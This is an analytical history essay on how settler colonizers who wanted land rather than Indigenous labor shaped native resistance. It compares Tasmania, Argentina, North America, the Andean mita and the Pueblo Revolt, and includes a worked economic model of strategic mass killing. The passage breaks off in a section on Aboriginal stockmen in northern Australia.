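# Indigenous resistance to settler colonizers who wanted land rather than labor

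## Colonizers who wanted land and colonizers who wanted workers

In extractive colonialism, colonizers live off the work, taxes or tribute of the native population. In settler colonialism, newcomers come to stay and replace the native society on its land. Many colonies combined the two, but the difference in aim strongly affected how native people could defend themselves. If they stopped working, rulers who lived off them lost income, but settlers who wanted only their land might lose nothing.

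Spanish Peru is a clear example of extractive colonization. Silver mining at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, grew rapidly after 1545. *Free and unfree labour in the colonial Andes* reports that the site produced 90 percent of the Viceroyalty of Peru's silver during the boom. In the 1570s the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, organized a labor draft called the *mita*. Communities in sixteen provinces had to send a set number of men aged eighteen to fifty to work for particular mining businesses, and by the end of the decade about 13,000 men were arriving each year. Native men also owed the Crown tribute in money. The draft was harsh, and Andeans went to great lengths to escape it. But silver production depended on their labor, so the Crown had a selfish reason to want Andean villages inhabited.

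The British in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, did not need Aboriginal labor because they brought their own workers. They landed officially in 1803, and *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) puts the number of convicts they transported there over fifty years at 73,500 or more. The Crown took the grasslands where the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the palawa, hunted, granted them to free settlers with capital, and supplied those settlers with cheap convict labor. By 1842 the colonial authorities had shipped most of the surviving palawa to small islands offshore, and the sheep runs continued to operate without them.

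### The logic of elimination

Patrick Wolfe (1949–2016), a historian who worked in Australia, developed the best-known theory of settler colonialism. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that settlers get rid of native people primarily to gain access to territory, and use race, religion and "civilization" as justifications. He used the term "logic of elimination" for settler societies' resulting drive to remove native peoples as owners of land, by killing, expulsion or assimilation. He distinguished this logic from genocide, since it has at times become genocidal but can also operate without mass killing.

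His most quoted line is that "invasion is a structure not an event". After the landing and the battles end, each generation of settlers still has to hold the land against people with an older claim, so elimination continues by other methods. Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, gives examples from after the frontier wars. The US government broke up reservations into individual plots and defined who was an Indian by fractions of ancestry, while Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families to make them white. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism?*, Wolfe described assimilation as getting rid of natives "by converting them into settlers".

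The theory's comparison of native people with the Africans enslaved by the same settlers matters most for resistance. An enslaved woman's child belonged to her owner and added to the owner's wealth, while a native child was one more person on land that settlers wanted. Slaveholders therefore preserved their slaves, "carefully—albeit not kindly", as Wolfe puts it, and the enslaved population of the United States kept growing after slave imports ended in 1808. The rules of descent followed the same pattern. One African ancestor was enough to make an American Black, whereas white ancestry made a person less of an Indian. Wolfe remarks that if Australia applied the American rule for Blackness to Aboriginal ancestry, it could become an Aboriginal nation overnight.

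The settlers' treatment of Indians and enslaved Africans comes fairly close to a controlled comparison. The same settlers held both peoples in contempt, so racism alone cannot explain why they bred Africans and drove off Indians. But enslaved Africans differed from Indians in two ways. They were useful to the settlers as workers, and they had no prior title to the land. The comparison therefore can't show how settlers would have treated a people who both did the work and owned the land.

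Settlers usually tried native labor first but, in Wolfe's account, tended to give it up before long, with exceptions such as Andean mining and the Australian cattle industry. He offers several reasons: it was bad policy to depend on a population one was trying to get rid of, native workers could run away to kin who lived all around them, and they died in large numbers of diseases to which Africans, as long-standing neighbors of Europe, had been exposed for centuries. Native people's ability to work was not the reason. Queensland planters avoided relying on local Aboriginal people and shipped in Fijians, while colonizers in Fiji dismissed Fijians as useless and imported South Asians. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, the founder of New Orleans, advised the French crown to trade local Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, arguing that neither would find it easy to escape in the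 other's country.

Colonizers could partly choose their labor dependence, meaning how much they would lose if Indigenous people stopped working for them. A power with ships and a supply of convicts or slaves could reduce that dependence toward zero.

Lorenzo Veracini, the other historian most closely tied to the theory, makes a similar distinction. An extractive colony may exploit Indigenous people for resources without leading to permanent settlement. A settler colony "seeks to establish a new society on an acquired territory" and deliberately displaces and eliminates the inhabitants. Veracini calls these methods "transfer" and distinguishes 26 kinds, as Schayegh (2024) notes in a history of the field in *Settler colonial studies*. Wolfe insisted on two sides, native and settler, but Veracini describes a triangle of settlers, Indigenous people and the home country. The home country matters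 to anyone looking for leverage because an imperial government might want something its settlers did not.

Schayegh points out that settler colonial theorists have in principle counted as settler colonies only those places where the settlers became a majority and won independence. In practice, this means the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and arguably Israel. It excludes French Algeria, which had a vast settler population, because the settlers lost. If a study of what native resistance could achieve uses this definition, its answer is decided in advance, because every case where resistance won is excluded. Defining settler colonies by what the newcomers wanted avoids this problem. It also includes Argentina, where the state openly sought land on the frontier in the 1870s, although Veracini has written that the settler colonial paradigm "remains inapplicable to Latin America".

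### Tasmania, Argentina and North America

Tasmania is an island of about 65,000 square kilometers off the south coast of Australia. Its Indigenous people, the palawa, had lived there for at least 40,000 years. Historians usually sort them into nine groupings, each made up of bands of 30 to 80 people. Nobody knows how many palawa there were when Europeans came, and guesses have ranged from 800 to 20,000. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's models produce estimates from 3,848 to 12,106, and they think the true number was above the 3,000 to 5,000 that scholars favored in the 1970s. The colonists at first kept to two river estuaries. After 1815 they moved inland with sheep, which they raised for mutton and then, from the early 1820s, also for fine wool to sell in London. The best pasture was the open country that the palawa had made by regular burning to attract game, so the settlers wanted the same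 land that fed the palawa. The fighting was worst between 1825 and 1831.

In Argentina, colonizers wanted the Pampas and Patagonia, home to Mapuche, Ranquel, Tehuelche and other peoples who had long raided the ranching frontier on horseback in attacks called *malones*. The army took the region between 1878 and 1885 in campaigns that Argentines call the Conquest of the Desert. *Decolonial Responses to the Conquest of the Desert* (Serrano 2025) reports that the government told Congress about 20,000 Indigenous people lived north of the Negro and Neuquén rivers, 1,800 to 2,000 of them fighters. The figure may be too low, because the government was asking for money and a small number made the campaign look easy. Congress paid for the war by selling subscriptions on land the army had yet to conquer, and subscribers could take either the land or their money back with interest. The state gained more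 than 60 million hectares. The government wanted farmland, an end to the raids, and a firm hold on Patagonia before Chile got one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Conquest of the Desert*, the war minister, Julio Argentino Roca, said the aim was to expel, subjugate or wipe out the Indians. Estate owners did force survivors to work, so labor had some importance, but acquiring workers was not the reason people subscribed.

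North America contains a few hundred separate cases, spread over the period from the first lasting English colony in 1607 to the end of the US frontier wars in 1890. Estimates of the population north of Mexico before Columbus range from Douglas Ubelaker's figure of about 2 million to Henry Dobyns's 18 million. The US census of 1900 counted about 237,000 Indians. Settlers wanted farms above all, and in the Southeast they wanted cotton land. There the United States uprooted some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws, mostly in the 1830s, and planters moved in hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black workers. Wolfe persuasively treats the removal and the spread of plantation slavery as a single process, since the planters already had a labor force and needed land for it to work. North America differs from the other two frontiers in how long the conflict lasted and in the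 presence, for much of that time, of rival European powers with whom native nations could deal.

### What disease did

Native populations collapsed on all three frontiers, and war was not the only cause. Researchers have come closest to separating the causes in Tasmania. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart worked backward from the survivors, of whom at least 311 were alive in January 1831. Their simplest model sets the 1795 population at 100. In it, venereal diseases, which sealers brought in from the late 1790s, lower births enough to reduce the population to 70 by 1830 on their own. Adding the lung diseases that spread after 1827 reduces it to 43, and adding the fighting and the loss of hunting grounds and coastline reduces it to 8. If 311 people were 8 percent of the original population, that population was about 3,850. The larger estimates come from adding a severe form of scabies from 1816 on.

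The model's middle drop looks too large. Five recorded outbreaks between 1829 and 1833 killed on average 27.2 percent of the people exposed, and the model subtracts 27.2 points from the original 100. It should instead subtract 27.2 percent of the 70 still alive, which leaves 51 rather than 43. The 27.2 percent rate may also be too high, because the outbreaks struck palawa whom the British had gathered at missions and a penal station, where infection would spread fast, although colonists did report deaths and shrinking camps elsewhere. Even with the correction, disease and infertility would have roughly halved the palawa without any war, and dispossession and violence then removed most of the rest.

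The violence killed perhaps 800 palawa, an estimate that assumes four palawa were killed for each of the roughly 200 Europeans killed. Far more probably died because the war disrupted their food supply. Hunger also weakens the immune system, so a band that had lost its hunting ground to sheep was more likely to die of influenza. Smallpox, a major cause of death elsewhere, seems never to have reached the island.

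*The spread of smallpox and other infectious diseases in native populations* (2025), an editorial in the medical journal *Medicina*, summarizes Robert Christensen's research on Argentina. He found that a smallpox epidemic among the defeated Indigenous survivors killed more people than combat did, especially as it spread through the camps where the army held its prisoners. Because the epidemic spread among people already captured, it explains much of the death toll but little of the defeat.

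Epidemics struck North America repeatedly over three centuries, often before many settlers had arrived. In 1837 smallpox reduced the Mandan, a farming people on the upper Missouri, from somewhere between 1,600 and 2,000 to fewer than 200 within months, when hardly any settlers lived nearby. A people with such losses had little strength left to fight settlers when they did come, whatever its tactics.

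### What ordinary resistance takes for granted

Most of the familiar methods weak populations use to resist strong rulers depend on the ruler needing the people who resist. Strikes stop production that somebody wants, boycotts deprive merchants of customers, and tax refusals deprive a treasury of expected revenue. The mine owners of Potosí lost silver when draft workers fled their villages in the Andes, but a Tasmanian landowner lost no labor when a palawa man declined to herd sheep, because a convict was already doing it.

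The same assumption underlies much modern thinking about guerrilla war. Population-centric counterinsurgency is the doctrine that an occupier defeats rebels by protecting and winning over the population. David Galula, a French officer who had served in Algeria, wrote a classic statement of it in 1964, and the US Army and Marine Corps drew heavily on his work for their 2006 manual. Rebels get their food, recruits and information from civilians. Brutalizing civilians drives them toward the rebels, while keeping them safe gradually cuts the rebels off. On this view, restraint is good strategy for an occupier, and a resistance movement can count on an occupier's cruelty to backfire.

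Guerrillas have worn down occupiers who needed the local people to stay, obey orders and pay taxes, but without further argument this evidence does not apply to settlers who wanted land. An occupier who wants the country empty can cut rebels off from civilians by removing the civilians. Argentina's Law 947 of 1878 called for this, ordering the army to subdue the Indians of the Pampas or drive them beyond the Negro and Neuquén rivers. Cruelty could still provoke more raids, which killed people and cost money. But the disappearance of the local population, which would have ruined the mine owners of Potosí, was no loss to people who had subscribed for the land.

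Indigenous people whose labor colonizers did not need could still inflict damage, and some could make treaties or find powerful allies abroad. Any of these might give them leverage, meaning something a weaker party can withhold or inflict that makes the stronger party change its behavior. The records of Tasmania, Argentina and North America can be used to examine how much leverage each one gave, and for how long, against colonizers who would have been content to see Indigenous people gone.

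## Why needing people's work can restrain a ruler from killing them

A ruler who kills workers loses whatever they would have produced. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) builds this loss into a formal model. It predicts that mass killing (the killing of large numbers of defenseless people outside combat with an enemy's forces) is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money and labor produces little. In the model, mass killing is also more likely where the population is polarized between large groups and where institutions limit how unequally the winners can share the income.

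The theory treats killing as something a government might choose for gain, whatever hatreds accompany it. It also counts forced displacement as equivalent to killing, because both shrink the rival group. This is convenient for studying settlers, but it ignores the difference to the people affected. In this model, driving people across the Río Negro would count the same as massacring them on the near bank.

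### What a ruler gains and loses by killing

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, shows the ruler's calculation most clearly. It models a country of $N$ people in two groups. Each person produces output worth $\beta$, which the government taxes at rate $t$. The government also has an income $R$ from resources such as oil, so its total revenue is $t\beta N + R$.

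The group in power divides this revenue but must leave the other group at least a fraction $\lambda$ of an equal share per head. If $\lambda$ is 0, the rulers can keep everything, and if $\lambda$ is 1, they have to share equally. Fear of revolt, democratic rules or foreign pressure could each raise $\lambda$.

Now suppose that the group in power could remove the other group completely. For each person removed, it would save the share it owed that person and lose the tax that person paid. Removal therefore pays when

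$$\lambda\,\frac{t\beta N + R}{N} > t\beta.$$

The left side is what each member of the weaker group costs the rulers, and the right side is what each member brings in. Without resource income, the left side is $\lambda t\beta$, which can never be more than $t\beta$, so the rulers never gain by killing. Raising resource income $R$ increases the cost of sharing without making anyone's work more valuable.

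Rulers also have no reason to kill a group when $\lambda$ is 0, because they can already give it nothing. Esteban and colleagues therefore predict that outsiders who force a bad government to treat a minority more fairly may make massacre more attractive. They assume a separate limit on how many people the rulers can kill before foreign armies step in. Under that limit, the rulers either kill as many as they can or kill nobody, because a small massacre reduces tax revenue and barely changes the shares.

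Labor dependence enters this calculation through $t\beta$, the part of people's output that reaches the ruler. What they produce for themselves doesn't count. A palawa band might have lived well by hunting on the Tasmanian grasslands, but the colonial treasury and the sheep owners got nothing from it, so for them $t\beta$ was about zero. Any land the band kept was therefore a pure loss to the settlers.

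Esteban and colleagues intend $R$ to cover revenue that needs little labor. Most of Potosí's silver income falls outside $R$, because the mines needed thousands of drafted Andean men to dig. If imported convicts had worked the same deposit, the income would have counted as $R$ from the Andeans' point of view. So the protection that a mine or a pasture gives to local people depends on who works it.

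### When the weaker group accepts peace

The published version also models when the two groups avoid war. Group $j$ rules and group $i$ does not, and their populations, $N_j$ and $N_i$, sum to $N$. The ruling group divides the income, and group $i$ either accepts the division or fights. A war destroys output worth $d$. Group $i$ wins with probability $N_i/N$, its share of the population, and the winner can then eliminate the loser. Both groups discount income in later periods by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0.9$, income next period is worth 90 percent of the same income now.

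The condition for peace is

$$R < (d - \beta N)(1 - \delta) + \delta\beta N_j.$$

It can be derived by comparing what group $i$ expects from war and from peace. Suppose that group $i$ wins a war and removes group $j$. It takes this period's income, less the damage, which is $R + \beta N - d$. In every later period it has the resource income and the output of its own members, $R + \beta N_i$. A payment repeated in every later period is worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times its size today, so victory is worth

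$$R + \beta N - d + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(R + \beta N_i).$$

The losing side gets nothing, because the winner removes it. The value of going to war is therefore the value of victory multiplied by $N_i/N$.

Under peace, the ruling group keeps the resource income. It also controls this period's output, so group $i$ gets only its own output from the next period onward, worth $\delta\beta N_i/(1-\delta)$. Group $i$ stays at peace if

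$$\frac{N_i}{N}\left[R + \beta N - d + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(R + \beta N_i)\right] < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\beta N_i.$$

Multiplying both sides by $N(1-\delta)/N_i$ gives

$$R + (1-\delta)(\beta N - d) + \delta\beta N_i < \delta\beta N.$$

Moving everything except $R$ to the right, and using $N - N_i = N_j$, gives the condition for peace.

Resource income is on the left because it is the main prize of the war. War damage $d$ makes peace more likely, but it happens only once, so it has the small weight $1-\delta$. Current output $\beta N$ has the same weight and makes peace less likely, since the winner can seize it. The last term, $\delta\beta N_j$, represents what group $i$ would risk in a war. If defeated, it would lose all its future earnings, and defeat is more likely when the ruling group is large.

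In the derivation, unlike in the ruler's calculation, productive work protects group $i$ by giving its members a livelihood they don't want to risk. People who earn almost nothing in peacetime may fight even when they are very likely to lose.

### A worked example with unequal productivity

Both versions of the condition above assume that everyone is equally productive. Esteban and colleagues note that this assumption isn't essential and that, other things being equal, the less productive group would be more likely to become the victim. The extension below and all its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

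Let members of group $i$ produce $\beta_i$ each and members of group $j$ produce $\beta_j$. Total output becomes $\beta_i N_i + \beta_j N_j$, and the same steps as before lead to

$$R < (1-\delta)(d - \beta_j N_j) + \beta_i(\delta N - N_i).$$

For a ruling group of 300 and a weaker group of 100, with $\delta = 0.9$, $d = 500$, $\beta_j = 1$ and $R = 150$, the first term on the right is $0.1 \times (500 - 300) = 20$ and the second is $\beta_i \times (360 - 100) = 260\beta_i$. Peace therefore requires resource income below $20 + 260\beta_i$.

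| Output per member of the weaker group, $\beta_i$ | Resource income must be below | Value of war to the weaker group | Value of peace to the weaker group | Result when $R = 150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 575 | 900 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 150 | 450 | 450 | Peace fails, just |
| 0.1 | 46 | 350 | 90 | War |

With $\beta_i = 1$, a one in four chance of a prize worth 2,300 has an expected value of 575. Peace is worth 900, so group $i$ keeps the peace. When $\beta_i$ falls to 0.1, the prize is still worth 1,400, because most of it is resource income. A one in four chance of winning it is worth 350, while peace is worth only 90. Group $i$ therefore fights, despite a three in four chance of losing and being eliminated. The break-even point is $\beta_i = 0.5$, where $R$ equals the threshold.

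The example doesn't depend on group $i$'s ability to work. The drop in $\beta_i$ from 1 to 0.1 could equally represent a people losing their hunting grounds to sheep runs. In that case the settlers themselves would have caused the fall that made war worth the risk.

### Tests on modern killings

In the 2010 version, Esteban and colleagues report that 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 included mass killings, compared with none of 23 wars between states. They argue that this is because the two sides in a civil war will share a country afterwards, so the size of the losing group affects what the winners can keep. When two states fight, neither has a claim on the other's budget. Frontier wars resemble civil wars in this way because the settlers meant to live on the land they were fighting over.

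*Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016) reviews the published statistical tests, which cover the world from 1960 to 2007 and use data on mass killings from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group. Countries with oil income or diamond production had a higher risk of mass killing. Income per head, foreign trade, civil war and a mass killing in the previous year were also statistically significant. The level of democracy had no robust relationship with the risk, although several earlier researchers had thought it decisive.

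To study ethnic groups, Esteban and colleagues used the Minorities at Risk dataset, which follows minorities around the world. Groups already involved in a civil conflict faced a high risk of mass killing. Groups whose home regions produced oil or diamonds were also more likely to become victims, and perpetrators targeted small, resource-rich groups more often. This fits the 2010 model, in which only the larger of two groups very unequal in size wants to commit mass killings.

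Good soil also raised the risk. This result is the closest to the settler case, because many settlers came for fertile land. But Hoeffler treats soil quality as a rough measure of rural income, so the result could also mean that killers target better-off farmers. It therefore doesn't show whether the killers wanted land or were simply looting.

The evidence for labor's protective effect is weaker than the evidence for resources. Income per head is an average for a whole country, so it is a poor measure of how much a ruler depends on one particular group. A rich country, for example, might get nothing from a minority's work. Testing the idea properly would require data on who works for whom.

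Even the result for resources is disputed. Hoeffler found only sparse evidence across the field that economic conditions affect the risk of mass atrocities. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, who studied genocides from 1960 to 1999, found no significant relationship with natural resource income, while Querido found one for oil and diamonds in Africa. Hoeffler also objects that rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, which a government's interest in oil revenue does not explain well. Few studies in the field deal well with reverse causation, such as atrocities that make a country poorer.

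Research on how armed groups fund their wars is more closely related to labor dependence. According to the studies Hoeffler reviews, rebels funded by foreign governments have less need to win over civilians and tend to kill more of them. But in one of those studies, by Wood, rebel income from gemstones and drugs had no such effect. If this reasoning is right, it applies strongly to a colony like Tasmania, which could get soldiers, capital and workers from Britain.

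### A test from before 1945

A much older case, the persecution of Jews during the Black Death, gives more direct evidence that economic usefulness can protect a minority. The plague killed about 40 percent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama 2019) examines 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a known death rate. About half of them massacred or expelled their Jews.

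During the Black Death, towns where more people died were less likely to persecute Jews. Jedwab and colleagues suggest that Jewish credit and trade became more valuable as the economy collapsed. At a given death rate, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or served the trading sector, and more likely where people were inclined to believe that Jews had poisoned the wells. Towns that attacked their Jewish communities also grew more slowly over the following centuries.

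This is better evidence than the modern country averages because it compares towns where the minority did different kinds of work. But the protection was far from complete, and it disappeared when other people could do the same work. Jedwab and colleagues cite research by Becker and Pascali, which found that persecutions became more frequent in Germany after the Reformation, when Protestants began to compete with Jews in moneylending.

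The study supports the claim that usefulness can restrain killers. But the townspeople in these cases were not trying to take territory from the Jews, so the study does not show how strong the restraint would be if the useful people also occupied land the killers wanted. Some colonists killed people whose labor they needed.

Losing workers can be expensive. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) discusses cross-country research in which genocide lowered output per worker by about 10 percent, a loss that persisted ten years after the killing began. Rwanda's output fell by 58 percent in 1994, the year of its genocide, and took 17 years to recover to where it would otherwise have been. But national losses are a weak deterrent if the people doing the killing don't bear them, and Anderton and Brauer also mention Indonesia after 1966 as a case where mass killing appears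 to have improved the perpetrators' fortunes.

### How well the model fits colonial frontiers

The 2010 version opens with Thomas Jefferson threatening that a hostile tribe would be "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi". But its data, like those in the published tests, come from after 1945, when the settlers had already won on the frontiers in question and the governments in the dataset were dealing with oil fields, foreign aid and the United Nations.

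Adding older cases would not be simple, because the usual definitions exclude small peoples. Esteban and colleagues call 50,000 deaths the most accepted minimum for a mass killing. Recent estimates of the entire palawa population before colonization reach about 12,000, so even killing all of them would not have met that minimum. Much of the literature uses a lower cutoff of 1,000 deaths, according to Anderton and Brauer, who warn that many atrocities are missing from the databases. The estimate of 800 violent palawa deaths is also below that cutoff. The finding that killers target small groups may therefore understate the danger to the smallest groups.

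A more serious problem is that the published model bases victory on population share, which leaves out firearms, horses, supply lines and forts. By that measure, the palawa would have been favorites against the first British landing parties, and the Ranquel would have had better prospects against a small frontier garrison than against a large town. *Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910* compares Tasmania, California and Namibia and describes a pattern common to all three, which includes the native peoples' inability to compete with the invaders' technology.

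The 2010 version handles this better. Each side chooses how many resources to put into the war, and its chance of winning is its share of the total fighting effort, so a small army with good rifles could beat a larger population. The smaller group, facing possible elimination, fights harder to compensate. This seems closer to the frontier record than a fixed chance of winning based on population size.

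In the worked example with $\beta_i = 0.1$, group $i$ fights because it has a 25 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1,400. If the ruling group's guns cut that chance to 5 percent, war is worth only 70, less than the 90 available from peace, and group $i$ submits. The condition for peace is now met because group $i$ is too weak to resist, even though it is no safer in any ordinary sense.

On a frontier, even submission might not have secured peace. The peace condition assumes that the ruling group already controls the resource, and so has little to gain from attacking people who don't challenge it. But settlers usually wanted land that native people still lived on, and peace on the existing terms would not have given it to them. They had to buy it, share it or take it, and the choice between raiding and buying needs a separate model.

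The model's fixed populations are also misleading because of immigration. New arrivals, such as Tasmania's convicts, could replace lost workers, so settlers lost less by killing native people whose work had been useful. Immigration steadily worsened the native side's chances in a later war. A people that foresaw this had a reason to fight early, even if the terms on offer were tolerable. Settlers whose power was growing could not credibly promise to keep those terms once they no longer had to, which is known as a commitment problem.

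Finally, the model treats each group as a single actor. Individual settlers could profit from clearing native people off their grazing runs while the imperial government paid for the soldiers and dealt with the scandal. Jedwab and colleagues allow for a similar split in medieval towns, where officials collected taxes from Jews and so had more reason than the crowd to protect them. Where colonial officials valued native people's taxes, labor or trade more than the settlers did, native people's usefulness could protect them if the officials could control the settlers.

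## Refusing work and tribute where the colonizer depended on them

If a ruler loses income when workers die, workers can also reduce that income by refusing to work, withholding tribute or moving out of the ruler's reach. Income falls slowly if the warehouses are full and quickly if workers refuse at harvest or shearing time. The ruler then has to find other workers, force the old ones back or give them part of what they want.

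How much workers can win by refusing work depends on what the employer's alternatives cost. Suppose a stockman brings in $50 a week for a rancher and costs $10 in rations (the figures are invented). If he walks off and the job stays empty, the rancher loses $40 a week. But if a newcomer would replace him for $30, the rancher loses only $20 a week, and a strike can't push the stockman's wage above $30 for long. If the newcomer would work for $10, the stockman has no leverage. A rancher who can count on the police to bring back runaways also has little reason to raise wages.

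Strikers who can hunt nearby or stay with relatives can hold out longer than those who depend on their employer for food. Wolfe lists the ease of running away to kin among the reasons settlers gave up on native labor, and it also helped native workers stay on strike longer.

### The consent theory of power

Mohandas Gandhi applied this reasoning to British rule in India. In *Hind Swaraj*, his 1909 book on Indian self-rule, he wrote, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." A small number of British officials relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to govern hundreds of millions of people. Gandhi concluded that Indians could end British rule by withdrawing their help. In his noncooperation campaign of 1920–22, he asked them to leave government schools, courts and offices and to boycott foreign cloth.

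According to an entry in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010), Gandhi did not formally engage with theories of power. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, supplied the theory. In excerpts from his work published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), he begins with the fact that a ruler's own body and mind are no more powerful than anyone else's, so the ruler's power must come from other people. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp lists the sources of this power: authority, the number of people who obey or help, their skills, intangible factors such as habits and beliefs, material resources, and the means of punishing people. All of these depend on cooperation, including that of the police who do the punishing.

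Gene Sharp wrote that "obedience is the heart of political power" (quoted in McGuinness, 1993, *Gene Sharp's theory of power*). He regarded obedience as essentially voluntary, even under a regime of terror, because a frightened person can still refuse and accept the consequences. In his theory, a ruler's power disappears if enough people withdraw their consent.

The main objection, which McGuinness takes from a 1975 review by Lipsitz and Kritzer, is that it matters what the ruler wants. A ruler who wants only a thinly populated territory can kill or expel the few people who live there. An occupier who brings in enough people can run even a densely populated country without local help. Sharp's defenders can reply that such a ruler still depends on soldiers and settlers. McGuinness accepts this but points out that the ruler then needs the consent of those soldiers and settlers, so the native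 population has no consent to withdraw.

This objection is correct but incomplete. It describes the settler case almost exactly, but people a ruler doesn't need may be able to persuade others the ruler depends on. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung called this a "great chain of nonviolence", running from the oppressed through sympathetic intermediaries to the oppressor.

### Flight and rebellion in the Andes

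Andeans resisted the *mita*, the Potosí labor draft, mainly by leaving home. The draft applied to registered members of the drafted communities, so a man who moved away became a *forastero* (outsider) and no longer owed service. Others passed themselves off as *yanaconas*, descendants of people whom the viceroy Toledo had assigned to work outside the mines. *Viceregal Persistence versus Indian Mobility* describes huge numbers of runaways. They found protectors among ranchers, local officials, rival mine owners and *kurakas* (community headmen), who competed with the Potosí mine owners for workers.

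The draft shrank as people fled it. The last allocation, made in 1633, entitled the mines to 4,115 workers at a time, but in the 1660s and 1670s fewer than half of them came. Mine owners hired wage workers at higher pay to replace the missing men. Many communities sent silver instead of workers, and some mine owners kept the money without hiring anyone. In the 1680s another viceroy, the Duke of La Palata, tried to force more people to serve. He ordered a new census and extended the draft to forasteros, but people fled again, the rival employers protested, and his successor withdrew most of the plan.

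Between 1578 and 1610, Indigenous authorities persuaded Crown officials to reduce tribute as the population fell, but the mita quotas for mine labor hardly changed. When men fled, fewer were left to fill the same number of places, and the runaways gave up their rights to community land. Flight worked well for individuals because several employers wanted them, but it did little to change the terms for everyone else.

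Open rebellion came in November 1780. José Gabriel Condorcanqui, a kuraka from south of Cuzco, had gone to Lima and failed to win his communities' release from the mita. He took the name Túpac Amaru II, after the last Inca ruler, and hanged the local *corregidor*, the Spanish district governor. Corregidores had been forcing people to buy mules, cloth and other goods at inflated prices, a practice called the *reparto*, and the Crown had recently raised sales taxes. The rebels destroyed a Spanish force at Sangarará but failed to take Cuzco, partly because other kurakas brought thousands of Indigenous soldiers to the Crown's side. The Spanish captured Túpac Amaru in April 1781 and executed him the next month. Farther south, an army under Túpac Katari besieged La Paz for much of 1781, until royal troops broke the siege and executed him too. Estimates of the dead run as high as 100,000, most of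 them Indigenous.

The Crown gave up practices that had mainly enriched its local officials. The viceroy abolished the reparto in December 1780, during the war. In 1784 the Crown replaced Peru's corregidores with new officials, and a few years later it gave Cuzco its own high court. But it also moved against Indigenous leaders, banning Inca dress and portraits and removing many kuraka families from office. Tribute and the mita survived. Spain abolished the mita only in 1812, when a parliament in Cádiz was governing while Napoleon held the king prisoner. Even after such a destructive war, the Crown did not try to empty the highlands, because its revenue still depended on the people who lived there.

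### The Pueblo Revolt

The Pueblos, farming peoples in towns along and near the upper Rio Grande, drove their colonizers out. Spain founded its colony of New Mexico among them in 1598. The colonists found no rich mines, and EBSCO's *Pueblo Revolt* describes the entire Spanish system there as based on Indigenous labor. Settlers called *encomenderos* held royal grants entitling them to tribute from particular towns. Under the *repartimiento*, officials drafted Pueblo people to work on farms and ranches. Franciscan friars also wanted labor for the missions. Central New Mexico Community College's *The First American Revolution* describes friars and governors competing for Pueblo workers, with the encomenderos siding with whichever offered more.

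These demands fell on a shrinking population. A smallpox epidemic in 1640 killed about 3,000 Pueblo people, roughly a tenth of them, and a drought that began in 1666 brought famine in the 1670s. But Central New Mexico Community College's *Interpreting the Pueblo Revolt* points out that abuses of labor and tribute can't explain why the revolt came only after eighty-two years. Religion was also important. In 1675 the governor arrested 47 Pueblo religious leaders, hanged three and had others whipped. Po'pay, one of the men he had whipped, organized the revolt.

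Runners carried knotted cords from town to town to count down the days to the revolt. In August 1680 the Pueblos killed about 400 colonists, including 21 friars, then besieged Santa Fe and cut off its water. Around 2,000 survivors retreated to El Paso. A strike alone would hardly have achieved as much, but the colonists' dependence on Pueblo labor helps explain why the Pueblos could win a war. Because the colonists lived off Pueblo harvests, they had no need to bring in thousands of Spanish farmers, so there were fewer than 3,000 colonists among perhaps 17,000 Pueblos.

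The Spanish returned in 1692 under a new governor, Diego de Vargas. The National Park Service's *Their Own Worst Enemies* describes him touring the towns to receive formal submissions and persuading the people of Taos to leave their refuge in the mountains. The following years were bloodier, as Vargas retook Santa Fe by force in 1693 and crushed a second revolt in 1696. But the restored colony demanded much less of the Pueblos than the old one had.

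| Demand | Before 1680 | By about 1705 |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute to encomenderos | A cotton cloth or hide and a measure of maize from each household every year | None |
| Drafted labor | Work on Spanish farms and ranches, often unpaid | Nearly gone, except for defense |
| Support for the missions | Field work, herding and building | Tilling fields to feed the priest |
| Military service | Fighting alongside the Spanish | The best warriors, for expeditions against raiding peoples |

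The entries for 1705 are based on *Pueblo Relations* (2015), a blog history of the colony. *Native Peoples Magazine* goes slightly further, saying that the Spanish no longer attempted tribute grants or drafted labor. It adds that they formally recognized Pueblo land rights and stopped harassing the Pueblos over their religion.

These changes had other causes besides the revolt. The Crown was turning against encomiendas everywhere and had abolished most of the remaining ones by the early 1720s, so the Pueblos would probably have escaped that tribute within a generation anyway. Spanish officials also could not fight the growing raids by Apaches, Utes, Navajos and Comanches without Pueblo warriors. The Pueblos kept some leverage after the reconquest because the colony now needed them more as soldiers than as weavers and farmhands.

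### Strikes on Australian stations

The owners of cattle stations (ranches) in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal workers, unlike the landowners of Tasmania, who had convicts. According to Castle and Hagan's *The 'freeing' of unfree labour* (2001), cattlemen in the Northern Territory took the land, violently if they thought it necessary, and the survivors stayed on to work for them. Aboriginal stockmen knew the country well enough to track cattle across it. During the wet season, when the stations had little work, they left on ceremonial journeys and cost the owners nothing while they were gone. Before 1941 few owners paid wages. The legal rate was five shillings a week, but an owner could avoid paying it by supporting a worker's relatives.

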